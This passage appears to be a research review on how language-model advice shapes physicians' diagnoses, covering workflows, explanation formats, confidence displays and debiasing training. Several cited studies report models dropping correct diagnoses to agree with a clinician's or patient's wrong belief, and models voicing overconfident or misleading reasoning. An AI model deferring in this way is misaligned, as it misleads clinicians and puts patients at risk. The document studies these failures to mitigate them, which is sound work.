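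A wrong opinion also lowers a model's accuracy more when it is attributed to clinicians than to laypeople. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases. After each model had made a diagnosis, the researchers told it that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbors favored a particular wrong diagnosis. Every model's final accuracy was lower with clinicians than with neighbors, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The two messages also differed in other wording, but GPT-5-mini still scored lower with clinicians (65% against 72%) when only the source changed. Most of the other models were small, and the largest gaps were in models with medical training.

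Patients can mislead models too. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had models interview a simulated patient in 1,273 exam cases. When the patient believed in a wrong diagnosis and emphasized whatever supported it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 64.0% to 25.0%, while the reasoning model o1-mini's fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. Across the six main models, 47% to 81% of errors matched the patient's belief. The researchers compare this with the third expected by chance, but they had chosen the most plausible of the three wrong options as the belief, so more than a third of errors would probably have matched it even without the patient's influence.

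Those models are now old, but Manoranjan and colleagues found the same problem in current ones. They recorded each model's differential, then had a simulated patient insist on a different diagnosis without adding any new symptoms. When the patient's belief was wrong but close to the truth, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 11% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%. On exam cases, both lost about 12 points of accuracy, partly because they often switched to a third diagnosis. When the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations on average across nine models. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so users may get better results with them on.

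### Agreement that adds no evidence

Suppose a GP diagnoses a chest infection in 100 patients like the woman with chest pain. Seventy have an infection and 30 have a pulmonary embolism. A model given only the case names the right disease 80% of the time. The table shows what happens if the model is also given the GP's diagnosis and sometimes repeats it.

| | Never repeats the GP | Repeats the GP half the time | Always repeats the GP |
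|---|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom it agrees with the GP | 62 | 81 | 100 |
| Share of those who have an infection | 90% | 78% | 70% |
| Embolisms it points out | 24 | 12 | 0 |

Agreement from an independent model should raise the GP's confidence from 70% to 90%, but agreement from a model that always repeats the GP should not change it. The GP sees the same words in both cases, so a GP who wrongly assumes the model is independent will be too sure of the infection and less likely to test for a clot.

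We don't know how often this happens to real physicians. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, about the same share of both groups reported feeling more confident, so there is no sign that repeated answers raised confidence more than independent ones.

### Keeping the two lists apart

The simplest remedy is to hide the physician's answer from the model until the model has given its own. The physician writes a differential and saves it. Software then sends only the case to the model, in a new conversation, and stores the model's list. The physician then sees the two lists side by side. This procedure keeps any protection that writing first provides, because the physician still writes first. It also loses none of the physician's correct diagnoses, because they remain on the physician's own list.

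Lopez and colleagues recommend a similar "model-first" workflow for models that conform easily, in which clinicians get the model's differential before entering their own reasoning. The name is slightly misleading here, since a physician can still write a differential first and withhold it from the model.

Researchers have tested only part of this remedy. Every experiment that scored a model on the case alone shows how good the stored list would be, and GPT-4o's list was much better from the case alone than after it was given a misleading differential. But no trial appears to have had all physicians write their diagnoses first and then randomly varied whether the model was given them. So nobody knows how many more correct diagnoses physicians would make with this remedy, and the number could be close to zero if the model is not easily swayed by their answers.

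The "dual-system" remedy in the study by Zuo and colleagues does not test separation, because the model that made the diagnosis also saw the patient's mistaken belief. One model interviewed the patient, and o1-mini then read the whole conversation and made the diagnosis. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the interviewer, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 63.7%, probably in large part because o1-mini is a better diagnostician. With GPT-4o as the interviewer, accuracy fell by a point. The biased conversations still misled o1-mini, which scored 6 to 15 points lower on them than on neutral conversations by the same interviewers. It lost only 2 points when it interviewed the patients itself.

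Changing the prompt is easier than changing the software, but less dependable. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, GPT-5 again listed the right diagnosis about as often as it did alone, and it still benefited from an expert's input. In the study by Zuo and colleagues, a warning about patients' biases raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 2.5. Everett and colleagues prompted the model in their trial to analyze the case independently, but this evidently did not work well.

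Withholding the physician's diagnosis from the model protects only the model's first list of diagnoses. If the physician then disputes that list, the model may drop a correct diagnosis, as GPT-4o nearly always did when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The software should therefore keep the original list on the screen, and the physician should give little weight to a revision that follows an objection instead of a new finding.

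The case description can also reveal what the physician thinks. Physicians in the trial pasted in a complete description that someone else had written, but a GP in a clinic would often write their own. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians who reviewed LLM answers to real health questions noticed that when a user assumed a diagnosis, such as lymphoma, the model addressed that diagnosis without first asking about the wider symptoms. A GP who asks, "Which antibiotic for this chest infection?" has told the model their diagnosis. Even a GP who doesn't share their differential might describe the cough and fever but omit the swollen calf, which is the best clue to the clot. Sending the model the full record or a transcript of the consultation would reduce this problem, but neither would include answers to questions the GP never asked.

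## How explanations, stated uncertainty and framing change what physicians adopt

A physician who consults a model may see a diagnosis alone, a ranked list, a page of reasoning, a percentage or a warning. If one of these formats makes wrong suggestions easier to reject, a hospital could adopt it without changing whether physicians consult the model before or after making their own diagnosis. In the main experiment on this question, the formats differed by up to 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points between the two orders in the trial by Everett and colleagues. But the two studies used different tasks and scores, and changing the format also changed how often the advice was right.

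### Three formats for GPT-4's advice

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists in late 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz normally offers multiple-choice answers, but the radiologists had to type their own.

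Twenty-four of them worked without an LLM. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses ranked from most to least likely with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought). The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4 right | Gain in accuracy over no advice, in points (95% confidence interval) | Gave GPT-4's first diagnosis when it was wrong |
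|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% first, 80% anywhere | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.)

The group shown step-by-step reasoning was 7.2 points more accurate than the group shown a bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more than the group shown a list (3.2 to 16.3). Yet radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so a hospital might not find the best format by asking its physicians which they prefer.

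### How much of the gain came from better advice

Each format needed a different prompt, and the prompts changed GPT-4's answers. One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had a painful mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and more masses in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4 used the long blindness as a clue and named melanoma of the eye when asked to reason step by step, but when asked for a list of diagnoses, it put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not mention melanoma.

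GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first one when it gave a list of diagnoses, was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with a bare diagnosis and 13 with a list. Radiologists who copied it would therefore have scored 15 percentage points higher with reasoning than with a list, and 5 points higher than with a bare diagnosis, even if they never read the explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still did better. Converted from their coefficients, the odds of a right diagnosis with reasoning were about 1.7 times those with a bare diagnosis and 2.8 times those with a list. They also analyzed only the cases in which GPT-4's answers were equally good in every format. In those cases, reasoning lost its advantage over the list, with 94% of diagnoses right for reasoning and 96% for the list. Judging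 by the group sizes, these percentages come from only eight cases, and GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them. The result suggests that format hardly matters when the advice is good, but it is little evidence about the effect of format when the advice is bad.

Reading time may have mattered too. Adjusting for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers reduced the gain of step-by-step reasoning over no advice from 12.2 points to 4.6. That adjustment may remove some of the real effect, because a step-by-step explanation is necessarily longer than a bare diagnosis.

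### Following GPT-4 when it was wrong

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave its diagnosis about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis, although the researchers conclude that such reasoning helps physicians recognize errors. Radiologists who saw the list did worse than either group. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped more than a bare diagnosis mostly because it was right more often and persuaded radiologists when it was right.

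The radiologists' reaction to flawed reasoning is also evidence that they were not checking each step. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a faulty step-by-step explanation, they gave that diagnosis 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the explanation was sound. Some may have noticed the flaw and agreed with the diagnosis anyway.

The result for lists is more surprising, since a list is supposed to remind physicians of alternatives. In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. GPT-4's justifications may have made this worse, because they included reasons against the lower entries. For the woman with the eye mass, GPT-4 explained why each of the other four diagnoses fitted less well than the first. An unranked list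 without arguments, like the one Kostopoulou and colleagues gave GPs, might not have this effect.

The comparison is not entirely fair to lists, because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format. "Metastatic carcinoma" is a near miss for a melanoma that has spread, and a radiologist might easily make that mistake without the model. If GPT-4's errors in the list format were more often near misses, radiologists would have given the same wrong diagnoses more often in any format.

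### Why a fluent explanation can hide an error

An LLM can write a fluent case for almost any diagnosis, as GPT-4V did for the classifier's wrong labels in the trial by Xu and colleagues. Such an explanation can make a diagnosis sound more plausible without giving any evidence that it is correct.

For the woman with chest pain, a model might write that sharp pain, cough and fever lasting two days are typical of a chest infection. This is correct, so a GP who checks the reasoning against the record will find no mistake. The error is that the explanation omits the swollen calf and the long flight. To notice this, the GP has to compare the explanation with the patient instead of checking whether it is internally consistent.

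Suppose the model writes instead that a clot is unlikely because she has no leg swelling and has not traveled. A GP who has seen her swollen calf can reject this at once. If the model had written only "chest infection", the GP would have had no such claim to check. An explanation helps a reader catch an error when it includes a specific claim that the reader can check quickly. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a physician caught one such claim, a false report of fever. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

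In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with GP trainees in Germany, some participants said that fluent, plausible answers could be a source of bias, and three described a case in which a model's output had nearly swayed them. But Sánchez notes that none of the studies in his review directly tested whether fluency itself makes physicians more likely to accept an error. Researchers could test this by giving physicians the same wrong diagnosis and the same facts in polished and in clumsy prose.

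### Citations as support

Citations should be easier to check than a model's own reasoning, because they refer to sources outside the model. Chanda and colleagues gave physicians a system that searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, searched again if it had not found enough, and linked its answer to the sources. Before giving their final answer, the physicians rated whether each source supported the system's answer. The researchers told them to judge this separately from whether they believed the answer.

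| Physician's view of the citations | Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When citations seemed to support the advice, physicians accepted it much more readily, whether it was right or wrong. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions, and by majority vote the citations supported the system's answer in 154. The system was right in about 93% of those and 66% of the other 38, so trusting supported answers more was often sensible. But of its roughly 24 wrong answers, about 11 had citations that most raters found supportive. Rejecting every unsupported answer would have avoided the other 13 errors but also discarded about 25 right answers.

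An accurate, relevant source can still be unhelpful. A textbook passage saying that chest infections cause sharp pain and fever supports "chest infection", but because it was not written about this woman, it contains nothing about her calf.

The table does not prove that citations caused the switches. Nobody randomized which answers had supportive citations, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite the instruction. The 35% also comes from only 23 decisions.

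### Where a model's confidence comes from

A model can give a confidence level instead of reasons. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three common ways to obtain a confidence figure.

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in its diagnosis is to ask it. The model then writes a number such as "90%" or a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident". This answer is more generated text, not the result of a separate calculation, and models often remain overconfident when they are wrong.

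Another method uses the probabilities with which the model picks each piece of a word. If a word has *k* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, its uncertainty is

1 − exp[(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₖ) ÷ *k*]

For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the uncertainty is 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4), or 40%. This measures uncertainty about wording, which is only loosely related to uncertainty about the diagnosis. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to one diagnosis, but splits it evenly between "PE" and "pulmonary embolism", will appear uncertain.

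The third method is to ask the same question many times and compare the answers. If 15 of 20 answers name a pulmonary embolism, the confidence is 75%. Differences in wording matter less here, as long as the software recognizes synonyms. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time will have a confidence of 100%.

### Whether the confidence tracks accuracy

A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the model is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80%. Good calibration alone does not help a physician choose which answers to check. For example, two hypothetical models could each be right in 80 of 100 cases and perfectly calibrated. One reports 80% every time, which gives the physician no reason to check one case rather than another. The other reports 90% in 80 cases, of which 72 are right, and 40% in the remaining 20, of which 8 are right. A physician who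 double-checks only those 20 low-confidence answers will look at 12 of the second model's 20 errors.

Discrimination is a model's ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, and a model can have it without being calibrated. If a model's stated confidence is 98% when it is right and 93% when it is wrong, both figures are too high, but a hospital that knew the pattern could treat anything below 95% as a warning.

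The evidence from medicine is less encouraging than this example. With real patients in the Boston clinic, AMIE's confidence rose whether or not its list was right, so it did not distinguish right lists from wrong ones. Researchers are still trying to measure and improve confidence estimates in medical consultations, as in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026). Until a hospital has compared a particular model's confidence with its accuracy on patients like the hospital's own, a physician has little reason to take "90%" to mean that the model is right nine times in ten.

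How people respond to stated confidence also depends on where it appears. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions that were too hard for most laypeople, along with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Every group saw the same answers. Some participants saw no indication of uncertainty, and others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

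Shading the words made people agree with the model more, perhaps because most of the text was unshaded and looked reliable. The other two displays did not change agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also did less independent checking, such as searching the web or opening the links provided. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Physicians have more knowledge to draw on, but the result suggests that people can treat a detailed display of uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

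Direct evidence on physicians is scarcer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which 20 radiology residents read written breast-imaging cases with numerical risk estimates from an LLM. More training appeared to protect strongly against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the researchers want larger studies to confirm this. The estimates described the patient's risk, not how uncertain the model's answer was.

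### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

After their first trial showed that physicians with AI training still did worse with flawed advice, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, 72 physicians worked through six written cases. They could consult prepared recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a numerical rating and a colored light for that case.

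Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered the whole answer, as in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but the final diagnosis counted for far more. According to Syfrah (2026), the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis on the list and each correct finding earned one point.

Three models produced the light by rating their confidence in each recommendation. The registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Only two of them were therefore independent of the model whose advice they were rating. The planned rules for the colors used the average of the three ratings:

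| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

These rules compare the models' stated confidence with a measured rate of right answers. The comparison makes sense only if the confidence is calibrated. If ChatGPT is right on 90% of test cases and the three models usually report 95%, the light will hardly ever turn red, even when the advice is bad. Averaging was meant to reduce this risk, but it cannot remove a bias that all three models share.

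The trial tested the accuracy statement and the light together, so it cannot show which of them worked. A statement that ChatGPT is wrong in some share of cases applies equally to all six recommendations, so it might make physicians more suspicious of good advice as well as bad. A light that differs between cases can direct suspicion to the bad advice. The average over the six cases combines the effects on good and bad advice. Physicians gained about 15 points on the three cases with errors if the warnings made no difference to the three with good advice, or about 20 if the warnings lowered their scores by 5 points on the good cases. Separating the effects of the statement and the light would take four groups of physicians, given only the statement, only the light, both or neither.

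### When the light is wrong

Language models also generate the light, which can miss wrong recommendations and flag right ones. Suppose it turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. These invented rates illustrate how much the result depends on the number of wrong recommendations.

| Per 100 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
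| Red light, advice wrong | 35 | 7 |
| Red light, advice right | 5 | 9 |
| No red light, advice wrong | 15 | 3 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 88% | 44% |

In a clinic where the model is usually right, more than half the red lights would be false alarms. Physicians might then reject good suggestions or learn to ignore the light, and either would make the warnings less useful than they were in the trial.

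The three errors that did not get a red light could do more harm than with no light at all, because physicians come to trust a signal that is usually right and may take orange or green as permission to stop checking. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues behaved much like this when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer.

Natural errors may also be harder for the light to detect than planted ones. When a researcher inserts an error into a recommendation, the rating models can detect that it conflicts with their own assessments of the case. But if the case description itself is misleading, those assessments may all be wrong in the same way. If the GP's notes do not mention the calf, for example, three models may all assign high confidence to a chest infection, whereas a second physician who saw the patient might notice the leg.

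### Who answers for the diagnosis

Liu and Wu varied what physicians read about who was responsible for the result, while keeping the advice and its format the same. Their experiment, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, was published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in July 2026. The 96 Chinese physicians in the analysis each diagnosed ten cases adapted from licensing exam questions. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own if the two differed.

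One group read that the physician had full responsibility. Another read that physicians and AI developers shared it equally. A "dynamic" group received reminders of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed. The control group was told nothing about responsibility.

| Responsibility | Right final diagnoses | Difference from control, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – |
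| Full | 59.6% | 0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) |

Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no detectable difference, which gives some reason to doubt that liability alone keeps them alert. Reminding them at the moment of disagreement seems to have helped considerably. Liu and Wu suggest that shared responsibility makes physicians less careful, though they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

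However, the pattern is hard to explain. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI more and revised more than the control group, and the two groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. More revision should have helped both groups if GPT-5.2 was mostly right and hurt both if it was mostly wrong. For one to finish 22 points above the other, they must have differed in which suggestions they accepted. The published text doesn't give GPT-5.2's accuracy on the ten cases, which would help readers judge whether that is plausible.

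The researchers defined calibration as the gap between a physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0). The dynamic group's average gap was 0.04. A physician who was right in 72% of cases and equally sure of every answer would have a gap of at least 0.28. To average 0.04, physicians would have to be nearly certain of almost every right answer and have almost no confidence in the wrong ones. The researchers probably compared each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy instead. If so, the equal group was about 88% confident on average and right half the time.

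The group sizes are also odd. The paper describes simple randomization of 105 physicians, yet after nine were excluded for failing attention checks, exactly 24 remained in each of the four groups. Simple randomization would produce equal groups only about once in a thousand times, so the platform may have balanced them. The researchers recorded their plan with AsPredicted before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. A result this large from 24 physicians per group needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

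### Combining these measures with a written first answer

Several of these studies already included a clinician-first step. Everyone in Liu and Wu's experiment gave a diagnosis before seeing GPT-5.2's, so any benefit from the dynamic reminders would be in addition to any benefit from answering first. Such reminders are also easiest to build in this setting, because software can detect a disagreement only if the physician has recorded an answer. But the experiment had no AI-first group, so it cannot show whether answering first had any effect.

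The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, but they usually gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one. Answering first evidently does not remove the effect of persuasive presentation.

Xu and colleagues randomized both the order and the kind of explanation, but their trial was too small to show whether one changed the effect of the other. Physicians in the traffic-light trial could consult ChatGPT at any time and did not have to write an answer first. No trial appears to have randomized both warnings about an LLM's advice and whether physicians write a diagnosis before seeing that advice. Warnings and writing first could reinforce each other, since a red light on the model's answer of "chest infection" gives a physician who has already written "pulmonary embolism" a reason to keep that diagnosis. But a green light could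 just as easily persuade the same physician to abandon it.

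## Whether teaching clinicians to avoid bias works

Hospitals would not need to make physicians write a diagnosis before consulting a language model if physicians could learn to reject every wrong suggestion they saw. Researchers have tried four ways to improve how physicians think, mostly before LLMs existed: teaching them about named biases, giving them checklists, telling them to slow down, and having them use deliberate reflection. Reflection has the best evidence, but its effect is small, and some trials found no effect.

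### Lessons about named biases

The argument for these lessons starts from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive mode and a slow, analytical one. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry applied the theory to medicine in *Clinical cognition and diagnostic error* (2009), arguing that many errors arise when fast thinking goes wrong and slow thinking fails to correct it. He listed 32 biases that can affect a diagnosis and proposed teaching students to recognize them, monitor their own reasoning and counter any bias they suspect. The GP in the invented case would notice that they had settled on a chest infection very quickly, recognize this as premature closure, and ask what else could cause the pain.

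Medical schools still teach clinicians to avoid bias. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) describes a lecture for first-year emergency residents based on the premise that medical errors come mostly from faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge.

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested such teaching on 191 Canadian medical students during a four-week emergency medicine rotation. The first eight groups (145 students) took a 90-minute seminar modeled on Croskerry's approach, while the next three (46 students) had that time for private study. The seminar covered two biases: stopping the search after finding one diagnosis when the patient has two, and availability bias, which means choosing a diagnosis because similar cases come easily to mind. Seminar students practiced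 on cases with X-rays or heart tracings and got feedback. At the end of the rotation, students diagnosed six test cases hidden in their exam.

| Result in the exam | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon right diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a benefit of 10. The researchers also did not randomize the students, and more than three weeks passed between the seminar and the exam. Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation, because an earlier pilot study by the same group found no effect immediately after the seminar. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that novices may not rely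 on intuition enough to benefit, in which case the lessons might work better for experienced physicians.

Other studies suggest that people learn the lessons without becoming better at diagnosis. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, by Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, reviews 28 studies with 2,732 participants. Six of the studies tested teaching of this kind. In three, participants improved on tests of their thinking style or their knowledge of biases. The other three measured diagnostic accuracy, reliance on mental shortcuts or the ability to spot errors, and the teaching made no significant difference to any of these.

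One exception is a randomized trial by Jenkins, described in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. Mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. The cases were designed to provoke specific errors, so participants may have learned from the training what to watch for.

Students outside medicine also seem to benefit a little. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, pooled 41 studies of debiasing lessons and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), which means that the average student who took the lessons did better than about 60% of those who did not. Every trial in the review had a high or unclear risk of bias, and the researchers don't know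 whether the benefit extends to decisions outside the classroom.

To use such a lesson in the clinic, a physician has to notice a bias while it is happening. Even experts struggle to spot biases in other people's reasoning. Zwaan and colleagues gave experts in diagnostic error written accounts of how a clinician had worked up a patient, and the experts hardly agreed on which biases were present. They also found about twice as many biases when the account showed that the clinician was wrong, although the reasoning was identical. A GP has even less information when they do not yet know whether the diagnosis is right.

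### Checklists and instructions to slow down

Some checklists contain questions about a physician's thinking, such as whether they have considered the flaws of mental shortcuts. Others list diseases to consider for a given symptom. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* summarizes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues that compared both kinds with quick, intuitive diagnosis. Medical students were more accurate with a list of diseases, especially on difficult cases, but not with the checklist about thinking. For the woman with chest pain, a list that includes pulmonary embolism gives the GP a specific diagnosis to check, which a reminder to beware of shortcuts does not. The list of diseases works much like the early lists that Kostopoulou and colleagues gave GPs.

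In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested an online tool in a randomized trial of medical professionals in the UK, Ireland and North America, using cases written to induce bias. According to Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2020), the tool had no measurable effect overall, although interviews suggested that people's thinking improved. This is a reason to be cautious about physicians' own reports that a tool made them think harder.

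The simplest of the four approaches is to tell physicians to slow down and be careful and thorough, without giving them a list or procedure. Lambe and colleagues found seven studies in which researchers told participants how to reason, some asking for careful analysis and others for first impressions or a mix of both. Five found no significant difference in accuracy. *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* reports three more randomized experiments, in which telling novice, intermediate and experienced trainees to combine intuition and analysis did not change the probability they gave to the right diagnosis.

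One experiment in the review by Lambe and colleagues is closer to the problem of a misleading model. Practicing doctors in Israel diagnosed written cases that contained a misleading detail. Warning them that the cases might contain such details did not help. When they had to reconsider the diagnosis with the detail removed, their accuracy improved significantly.

An LLM's wrong suggestion is also a misleading detail, but it is easier to set aside than most because the physician knows which information came from the model. A GP could ask, "What would I diagnose if I had never seen the model's answer?" But it is hard to ignore something one has just read, and the experiment in Israel removed the detail for the doctors. A GP who writes a differential before opening the model also has no suggestion to ignore. The experiment therefore gives some indirect support to the clinician-first workflow,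 though it involved no computer advice.

### Deliberate reflection on one patient

Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues developed deliberate reflection to help physicians find evidence against their working diagnosis. It doesn't require them to know the names of any biases. Suppose the GP has examined the woman with chest pain and knows about her swollen calf and long flight. Her pulse is fast, her lungs sound clear and she is not coughing up phlegm.

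The GP writes down the first diagnosis, chest infection, and goes back over the case to list the findings that support it. The GP then lists the findings that count against it and those that an infection should have produced but that are missing. Next, the GP asks what the diagnosis would be if infection were ruled out, writes "pulmonary embolism", and makes the same three lists for it. After doing the same for muscle strain, the GP ranks the three diagnoses.

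| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest infection | Sharp pain, cough, slight fever | Swollen calf | Phlegm, crackling sounds in the lungs |
| Pulmonary embolism | Sharp pain, cough, fast pulse, swollen calf after a long flight | None; a slight fever is compatible | Shortness of breath |
| Muscle strain | Sharp pain on breathing | Fever, swollen calf | Injury, tenderness over the muscle |

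The GP's first diagnosis now looks weaker than the second, so the GP arranges a test for a clot. The column for missing findings matters because nothing in the notes draws attention to a symptom the patient does not have. The column can also reveal a gap in the examination. A GP who knows that these clots usually start in the leg, but has written nothing about the legs, can go back and look at them.

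Physicians do not always learn the full procedure for deliberate reflection. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, residents recorded videos explaining it. Of the 17 videos analyzed, 11 described it perfectly. Four did not make clear that one should finish with one diagnosis before thinking of the next, which may be important for the method to work, and two did not clearly include the findings that were expected but absent. Residents who explained the method were no more accurate on later cases than a control group, although the researchers had hoped that explaining it would help residents apply it.

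### How much reflection helps

In a well-known 2010 experiment, Mamede and colleagues induced availability bias in internal medicine residents. The residents studied a set of cases, then quickly diagnosed new ones, some of which resembled the earlier cases but had different diagnoses. When the residents went through the new cases again using deliberate reflection, their accuracy improved.

Lambe and colleagues found five studies of this kind of reflection, four of them run by overlapping teams. All five reported some benefit, although one found it only for complex cases. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) later tested the method in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. They had 186 students diagnose fictional cases from their first impressions or with a short or long version of reflection. Neither version made the students more accurate.

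Students may know too little for reflection to work on hard cases. But *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which availability bias led residents to misdiagnose cases of dengue fever, and reflection did not always correct their errors either.

Two meta-analyses give average effects.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Effect in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
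|---|---|---|
| Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* | Trials of guided reflection | 0.38 (0.23 to 0.52) |
| *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) | Trials of tools that aim to improve reasoning, for use at work | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29) |

Suppose physicians diagnose 6 of 10 hard cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 2 cases. An effect of 0.38 would add about 0.8 of a correct diagnosis per 10 cases, or one in every 13 cases, and an effect of 0.20 would add one in every 25. The lower figure leaves out three studies in which participants practiced with the tool beforehand, so it describes people who use a tool without training. The researchers looked for factors that made the tools work better and found none.

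Some of this benefit could come from spending more time on the case, as Lambe and colleagues point out. But a second look alone does not seem to achieve much. When Monteiro and colleagues let residents choose which of their diagnoses to review, half of the diagnoses were wrong, but the residents changed only 8% of the wrong ones. They picked wrong diagnoses for review somewhat more often than right ones, so they had some sense of where they had gone wrong, but they may have needed a method for finding the mistake.

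Most of these trials also used difficult or misleading cases that participants could reread, which favored reflection. A GP has to decide which cases to reflect on, and often has only memory and a few notes to go back to.

### Faulty habits or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why physicians make diagnostic errors. Croskerry and others mainly blame habits of thought. Lambe and colleagues cite data suggesting that most cognitive errors in internal medicine came from putting information together badly, not from inadequate knowledge. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, a 2026 teaching guide, takes the same view.

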